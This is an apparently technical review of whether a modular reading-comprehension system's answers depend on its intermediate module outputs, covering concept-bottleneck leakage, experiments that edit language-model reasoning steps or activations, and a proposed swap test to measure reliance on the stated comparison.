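The black-box baseline uses the same encoder and training settings as the answer network but doesn't receive the modules' sentence. It scored 64.0 exact match, while the answer network scored 72.4 with the sentence. Such a network could therefore probably have found most of the answer network's correct answers without that sentence.

The same comparison suggests that the sentence has some influence. The first-stage network can affect the answer only through the sentence, so the gain of 8.4 points must have come that way, apart from variation between training runs. At least 8.4% of the answers must have changed, and the true share could be much higher, because some changes may have turned right answers into wrong ones. The comparison stated in the sentence may not be what helped, because the sentence also names two worlds, which are usually the two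 candidate answers.

The Reasoning module's verdict was right on 74.0% of questions. If the network always followed the verdict, it would have to turn $72.4/74.0 = 98\%$ of the right verdicts into exactly right answers. That is unlikely because about one question in seven doesn't compare two worlds, and the displayed world names are sometimes wrong. More likely, the network answered some questions correctly even though the verdict was wrong. But the 74.0% comes from a different sample and has a margin of about four points. If the true figure were 78%, the required share would be only 93%.

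The examples in the paper seem to show the opposite. In all 11 examples with module outputs, the printed answer is the world to which Reasoning gives more of the effect property, even where the question asks for something else. One question is whether Seattle will have more or less sulfur oxides than St. Louis, and the printed answer is "St. Louis". Another is whether Thursday or Sunday had the lower crash rate, and the printed answer is "Thursday", the day with the higher rate. The paper presents both answers as correct, although the right answers are "less" and "Sunday".

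A network that always copied the verdict like this could not have scored 72.4. If half the questions ask for more and half for less, it would be right on only

$$0.5 \times 0.74 + 0.5 \times 0.26 = 50\%$$

of them. The printed answers may therefore come from the Reasoning module itself, in which case they reveal nothing about the answer network.

The displayed steps also can't fully explain answers to questions about which thing has less of something, because no module shows the sentence's comparison being reversed. If the system answers "Salt" when asked which village had less of the problem, a user can't tell whether the network overrode the sentence or failed to account for the word "less".

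### Rules against a network

Ren and colleagues' rule-based version must use the module outputs, because it has no other way to compare the worlds. When both versions had only the 1,074 labelled questions, the rules scored 54.3 exact match and the answer network 60.9. It is tempting to treat the difference of 6.6 points as the size of the bypass, but it combines three quantities:

$$6.6 = g + r - h$$

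$g$ is the network's gain from giving answers in a better form, $r$ is the share of questions where it overrules a wrong verdict and gets the answer right, and $h$ is the share where it overrules a right verdict and gets the answer wrong. If $g$ is 6.6 and both $r$ and $h$ are zero, the network never overrules the modules. With the same $g$, if $r$ and $h$ are both 15, it overrules them on 30% of questions, but the difference between the scores is the same.

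The gain from form could well be large. The rules can return a world or a word from a list of pairs such as "more" and "less", but not a number. The paper doesn't explain how the rules handle a question beginning with "which" that asks for less of the effect. If they return the world with more of it, they will be right about half the time on an even mix of questions asking for more and for less, however good the modules are.

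The rules trail by 6.3 points in F1, nearly as much as in exact match. If they lost mainly by answering "Salt village" where the reference was "Salt", they would earn partial credit in F1, and the gap there would be much smaller. Most of the difference must therefore come from answers with the wrong content, such as the wrong world or a world where the question required "less".

The full-data result is more suggestive. The modules learned from the same 1,074 questions in both experiments, so the whole 11.5-point gain, from 60.9 to 72.4, came from training the answer network on the much larger set of other questions instead. The answer network may have become better at applying the sentence to the question or at finding the answer directly in the situation.

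The small-data experiment probably also led the network to rely more on the sentence. The sentences it trained on were about the modules' own training questions, so they were probably more accurate than sentences about new questions. In the full-data experiment, the training questions were new to the modules, so perhaps a quarter of the verdicts were wrong. These errors made checking the sentence against the situation more useful, and the network had about nine times as many examples from which to learn to do so.

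### How a concept can carry more than its name

The module outputs themselves can also carry information to the answer that the named steps don't describe. Researchers have studied this leakage most closely in concept bottleneck models, which are usually image classifiers. In such a model, one part computes the labelled concepts $\hat{c} = g(x)$ from the input $x$, and another computes the answer $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$ from those concepts alone. The ROPES system would be similar if its answer network received only the question and the modules' sentence.

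Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, $g$ learns first and $f$ then learns from its predictions, which is how Ren and colleagues trained their two stages. In joint training, both parts learn together from the loss

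$$\lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{concepts} + \mathcal{L}_{answer}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of getting the concepts right.

Leakage is possible because the predicted concepts are usually soft values, such as probabilities. Suppose a model gives "black wings" a probability of 0.90 for every crow and 0.95 for every raven. A person would read both as "has black wings", and both would count as correct, but $f$ can use the difference to separate the two species. Joint training encourages this because using the difference reduces the answer loss while barely affecting the concept loss.

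In a medical example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. During training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the value for tumour aggressiveness. A doctor who corrects that value would unknowingly change the information about spread as well.

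The ROPES system blocks the simplest form of this leakage between its two stages, because the sentence leaves out the probabilities. The order of the two worlds, the exact words in each span, and the vectors that the modules pass to each other can still carry extra information.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, $I(a; b)$, which is how much knowing $a$ reduces the uncertainty about $b$. The total uncertainty about the answer is its entropy, $H(y)$, so the share of it that a value $v$ removes is $r(v) = I(v; y)/H(y)$. For concept $i$, with true value $c_i$ and predicted value $\hat{c}_i$, the leakage about the answer is

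$$r(\hat{c}_i) - r(c_i)$$

or zero if this difference is negative.

If knowing whether a bird really has black wings removes 10% of the uncertainty about its species, and knowing the model's predicted value for black wings removes 40%, the leakage is 0.3. A similar score measures how much extra information each concept carries about the others.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure leakage for all the concepts together. They train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true and the predicted concepts. If the second is better, the predicted concepts must contain extra information about the answer. On synthetic data, the leakage estimate generally fell as the team reduced the leakage they had built in. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for a quantity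 of information, so the method is still noisy.

Ordinary accuracy can completely fail to reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy, then replaced every predicted concept with its true value. The last column of the table below shows how far each model fell short of a classifier trained on the true concepts after this replacement.

| Dataset and model | Concept accuracy | Answer accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
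|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table, concepts as probabilities | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.0 points |
| Synthetic table, concepts as unbounded scores | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| Simple 2D shapes, stronger concept training | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.0 points |
| Simple 2D shapes, weaker concept training | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| 3D shapes, stronger concept training | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 points |
| 3D shapes, weaker concept training | 100.0% | 100.0% | 67.4 points |

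In the last row, every predicted concept was already on the correct side of 0.5, so the replacement only rounded values, for example from 0.93 to 1. The model's score still fell by 67 points, which means that its answers depended on the exact concept values. Its concepts therefore did not explain its answers, even though its step correctness was perfect.

A shortfall shows that these models leak, but they may also leak without one. Parisini and colleagues also found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed some of the concepts the task needed. The ROPES modules have gaps of this kind, since none of them subtracts, handles "less" or represents a world that the situation leaves out. Where the modules can't supply the answer, training pushes the answer network to rely on other information.

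### Adding a bypass on purpose

Some designers add a bypass because their labelled concepts are incomplete. A hybrid concept bottleneck model passes extra unlabelled values to $f$ along with the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) compares such a model with a strict one on photographs of 200 bird species, using only 22 labelled concepts for both. The strict model identified 47.6% of the birds, while a hybrid with 500 extra values identified 73.3%. The two predicted the concepts about equally well.

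Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra values supply what the labelled concepts lack and the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that a person changes when correcting that concept. To encourage this, the hybrid's training penalised wrong answers when all the concepts had their true values. The resulting model became more accurate as people corrected its concepts. For an average species, 4.3 of the five concepts it weighted most were also in the strict model's top five, compared with 2.0 without the penalty.

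*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that correcting a concept can make a model's answers much worse, even when the model comes arbitrarily close to meeting these conditions. The ROPES system could behave like this too. Suppose the answer network has learned that the modules usually get the comparison backwards when a situation contains a phrase such as "does not smoke", and so reverses their sentence in those cases. If a person corrects the sentence, the network will reverse the corrected version and give the wrong answer.

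Verghese and colleagues then trained hybrid models on bird photographs, using Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, and corrected 50 concepts one at a time in random orders. Correcting all 50 helped on average, but in 91.2% of these sequences the model's loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for corrections that raise the loss reduced this figure to 51.4%. The harm was usually small, and accuracy stayed at about 78%. But people will rarely correct every concept, so the model's performance after only some corrections matters in practice.

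The defence of leakage is strongest on accuracy. On explanation, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a strict model with incomplete concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. This conflates explaining the correct answer with explaining the model's answer. A strict model's concepts may not explain why the bird is a raven, but they do account for the model's answer, because the model computed it from them alone. When a model uses 500 unlabelled values alongside 22 concepts, the concepts account for only part of its answer.

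A compromise is to use a bypass only during training. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) describes a text model, CT-CBM, whose bypass is removed after training so that the final answers come from the concepts alone. Removing the situation from the answer network's input in the ROPES system would be a similar step, although the network would still need the question.

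### Editing the steps of a language model

Language models allow a more direct test of whether the answer depends on the intermediate steps, because they write those steps as text that an experimenter can edit. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses four tasks in which the intermediate structure determines the answer by a fixed rule. In the chemistry task, a model grades a student's answer by marking items on a checklist as true or false, and the grade is the number of true items. The other tasks are checking a claim by answering yes-or-no questions, checking a statement against a table by writing a query, and predicting a program's output by listing its variables line by line.

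The model first writes a structure and an answer. The team then edits the structure, keeps the input the same and asks the model only for a new answer. In one case, Qwen3-8B marked seven checklist items as true and gave a grade of 7. When the team changed one item to false, the model gave a grade of 6, correctly matching the edited checklist.

In an example of the programming task, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the intermediate value is 4 and the output is 8. If the team changes the 4 to a 7, a model that relies on the written value will answer 14, while one that recomputes the result from the code will still answer 8.

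Let $C(m)$ be the answer that structure $m$ implies. For question $i$, the model writes a structure $\hat{m}_i$ and an answer $\hat{y}_i$. The team then changes the structure to $m^*_i$, and the model answers again with $\hat{y}^*_i$. The first score, self-consistency, is the share of questions on which $\hat{y}_i = C(\hat{m}_i)$. The second, stricter score is the share on which both $\hat{y}_i = C(\hat{m}_i)$ and $\hat{y}^*_i = C(m^*_i)$.

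The gap between them is the share of questions on which the model seemed to follow its own steps but did not follow the edited ones. The table gives averages of the scores that Somov and colleagues published for the 12 models they tested.

| Task | Consistent before the edit | Consistent after the edit | Consistent both times | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 63% | 58% | 46% | 18 points |
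| Checking claims | 70% | 55% | 46% | 24 points |
| Checking tables | 29% | 48% | 22% | 7 points |
| Predicting program output | 46% | 30% | 23% | 24 points |

In its summary, the paper reports a gap of around 18 to 23 points on three of the four tasks, which matches the averages when the largest model is excluded. The small gap for tables is somewhat misleading, because the models were rarely consistent on tables to begin with. The loss was about a quarter of the initially consistent answers for tables, much the same as for chemistry, and about half for programs.

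Larger models did better on chemistry grading, but the largest, Qwen3-235B, did especially badly on programs. It was consistent with its own steps on 74% of questions but consistent both times on only 16%. Somov and colleagues' explanation is that models good at code can work out the answer from the program itself. If this also holds for reading, replacing RoBERTa with a stronger answer network would make the ROPES system more accurate but less dependent on its modules.

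The team also corrected structures that the models had got wrong, so that the edit agreed with the input. The models generally followed these corrections less often than they followed false edits. This counts against the objection that a careful model should ignore an edit that contradicts the input, although only questions that a model first got wrong need a correction, and those are probably harder.

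### Tools, prompts and training

In another experiment, Somov and colleagues had the models pass their structures to an external tool, which computed the answers. This cut the gap to less than three points in most combinations of model and task. They conclude that much of the original gap came from the difficulty of computing the answer in text, though where the structures were programs, they attribute it to models bypassing the structure and answering directly from the input. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, because the tool both does the computation and prevents the bypass.

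Like the rules in the ROPES system, the tool makes the answer depend on the intermediate structure by design, and it lowers accuracy in a similar way. Average accuracy fell from 49% to 28% on tables, from 59% to 50% on claims and from 40% to 30% on programs, but barely changed on chemistry grading. Badly formatted requests to the tool may cause some of this loss, but relying on a wrong structure also produces wrong answers.

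Instructions helped less. The strongest version told the models to treat the structure as "the ultimate truth", even against common sense. On claims, this raised the average share of answers that were consistent both times from 46% to 51%. The effect varied a lot between models. Qwen3-32B's share rose from 50% to 76%, while Qwen3-8B's fell from 31% to 21%.

The team also trained two models on pairs of answers, rewarding answers that followed the edited structure over those that kept to the original. They report that this improved reliance substantially. The largest gain was for Qwen3-8B on chemistry grading, where the share consistent both times rose from 52% to 73%. Qwen3-8B also gained seven points each on tables and programs. Llama-3.1-8B gained 12 points on programs, although its results varied widely between training runs, and three points or less elsewhere. On claims, training raised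 Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 63% to 92% while the share consistent both times went from 31% to 29%, so accuracy can improve greatly without any gain in reliance.

All 12 models date from 2024 or 2025, and the team turned off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode, so the results may not apply to newer models trained to reason at length.

### Changing activations and deleting sentences

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, September 2026) found much stronger reliance on the written intermediate results. Qwen3-4B was given chains of made-up facts to follow, with invented names so that it could not answer from memory. Each answer required two to six lookups, and the model had to write down the result of each one.

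They changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token, instead of editing the text. At the tokens where the model had written one result, they inserted the activations from a run with a different result. The model then gave the answer implied by the other result in 76.9% of cases, compared with about 11% when they inserted the same activations at a random position.

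Editing the text of the same steps changed the answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the stated steps. However, some of the difference between the two figures may come from the limits of their method, because changing the activations of the underlying fact in the prompt changed the answer as predicted only 83% of the time. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, reached only 54.8%, and its figure fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six.

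The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the contrast with the results on programs. A model has few ways to follow a chain of invented names to the answer without the intermediate results, whereas a short program can be easy to run directly. ROPES lies somewhere in between. A modern model gave acceptable answers to 65% of an altered set of ROPES questions without seeing the text, so many of the answers can be reached without the named steps.

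Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the written reasoning of 16 models. A deletion changed GPT-5.4's judgement of a film review only 0.1% of the time, but changed DeepSeek-R1-70B's answer to a mathematics problem 92.5% of the time. On five of six tasks, deletions changed the answers of OpenAI's o4-mini 74% to 88% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty credit reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks for the difference, although DeepSeek-R1-70B did not have this training itself and instead learned to reason by imitating the outputs of a larger model that did.

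Deleting a sentence is a weaker test than changing its content. If five sentences all show that a review is negative, deleting one should not change the judgement, even if the model uses all five. GPT-5.4 reached the original judgement from a single sentence 98% of the time, which fits this explanation.

The o4-mini result on film reviews is also odd. Given only one sentence of its reasoning, the model reached its original judgement 1.6% of the time, whereas guessing between positive and negative would match it about half the time. Missing or unreadable answers could produce such a low figure, and would also make deletions appear to matter more than they do. The mathematics result is more convincing, because losing an intermediate number can make a problem unsolvable.

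### A swap test for the five-module model

A simple test of whether the ROPES system's answers depend on its module outputs could be to run the trained answer network on a question, replace "larger" with "smaller" in the modules' sentence or the reverse, and run it again with everything else unchanged. The test would measure the share of questions on which the answer flips as the new sentence implies.

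Editing text is the right method here, despite the results on activations, because the answer network receives the sentence only as text. The test would also cover two of the earlier modules, Comparison and Relation Classification. Because the Reasoning module is fixed arithmetic, reversing the output of either of those two reverses the word in the sentence.

Swapping only the word could miss a shortcut based on word order, so the experimenter should also swap the names. The question of which village had more people with developmental difficulties then has four versions.

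| Sentence given to the answer network | Answer if it uses the comparison | Answer if it returns the first village |
|---|---|---|
| Salt village has larger developmental difficulties than Sand village | Salt | Salt |
| Salt village has smaller developmental difficulties than Sand village | Sand | Salt |
| Sand village has smaller developmental difficulties than Salt village | Salt | Sand |
| Sand village has larger developmental difficulties than Salt village | Sand | Sand |

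A network that ignores the sentence would give the same answer all four times. For the matching question with "less", the answers in the second column would reverse. Such questions would show whether the network reliably performs the step that no module displays.

Let $s_i$ be the original sentence for question $q_i$ and $s^*_i$ the swapped one, let $a_i$ and $a^*_i$ be the model's respective answers, and let $C(q_i, s)$ be the answer that sentence $s$ implies for $q_i$. The test's score is the flip rate, the share of questions on which $a_i = C(q_i, s_i)$ and $a^*_i = C(q_i, s^*_i)$.

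A person would first have to mark each question as asking for more or for less, and set aside questions that don't offer a choice between two answers. With 500 questions, the margin of error would be at most about 4.5 percentage points. The test needs no new training once an answer network exists.

Reporting the flip rate separately for right and wrong verdicts would be useful. Swapping a right verdict makes the sentence false, so the answer may not change if the network checks the sentence against the situation. If swapping a wrong verdict, which corrects the sentence, doesn't change the answer either, a developer can't fix that answer by fixing the modules. The experimenter should also record the network's confidence, because a sentence may shift the probabilities of the two answers without changing which is higher.

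A second experiment could test why the sentence raised the score by 8.4 points by retraining the answer network with "larger" or "smaller" chosen at random in every sentence, leaving only the names of the worlds and the effect property informative. A score still near 72 would mean that the gain came from pointing out the candidates, while a drop to about 64 would mean that it came from the comparison.
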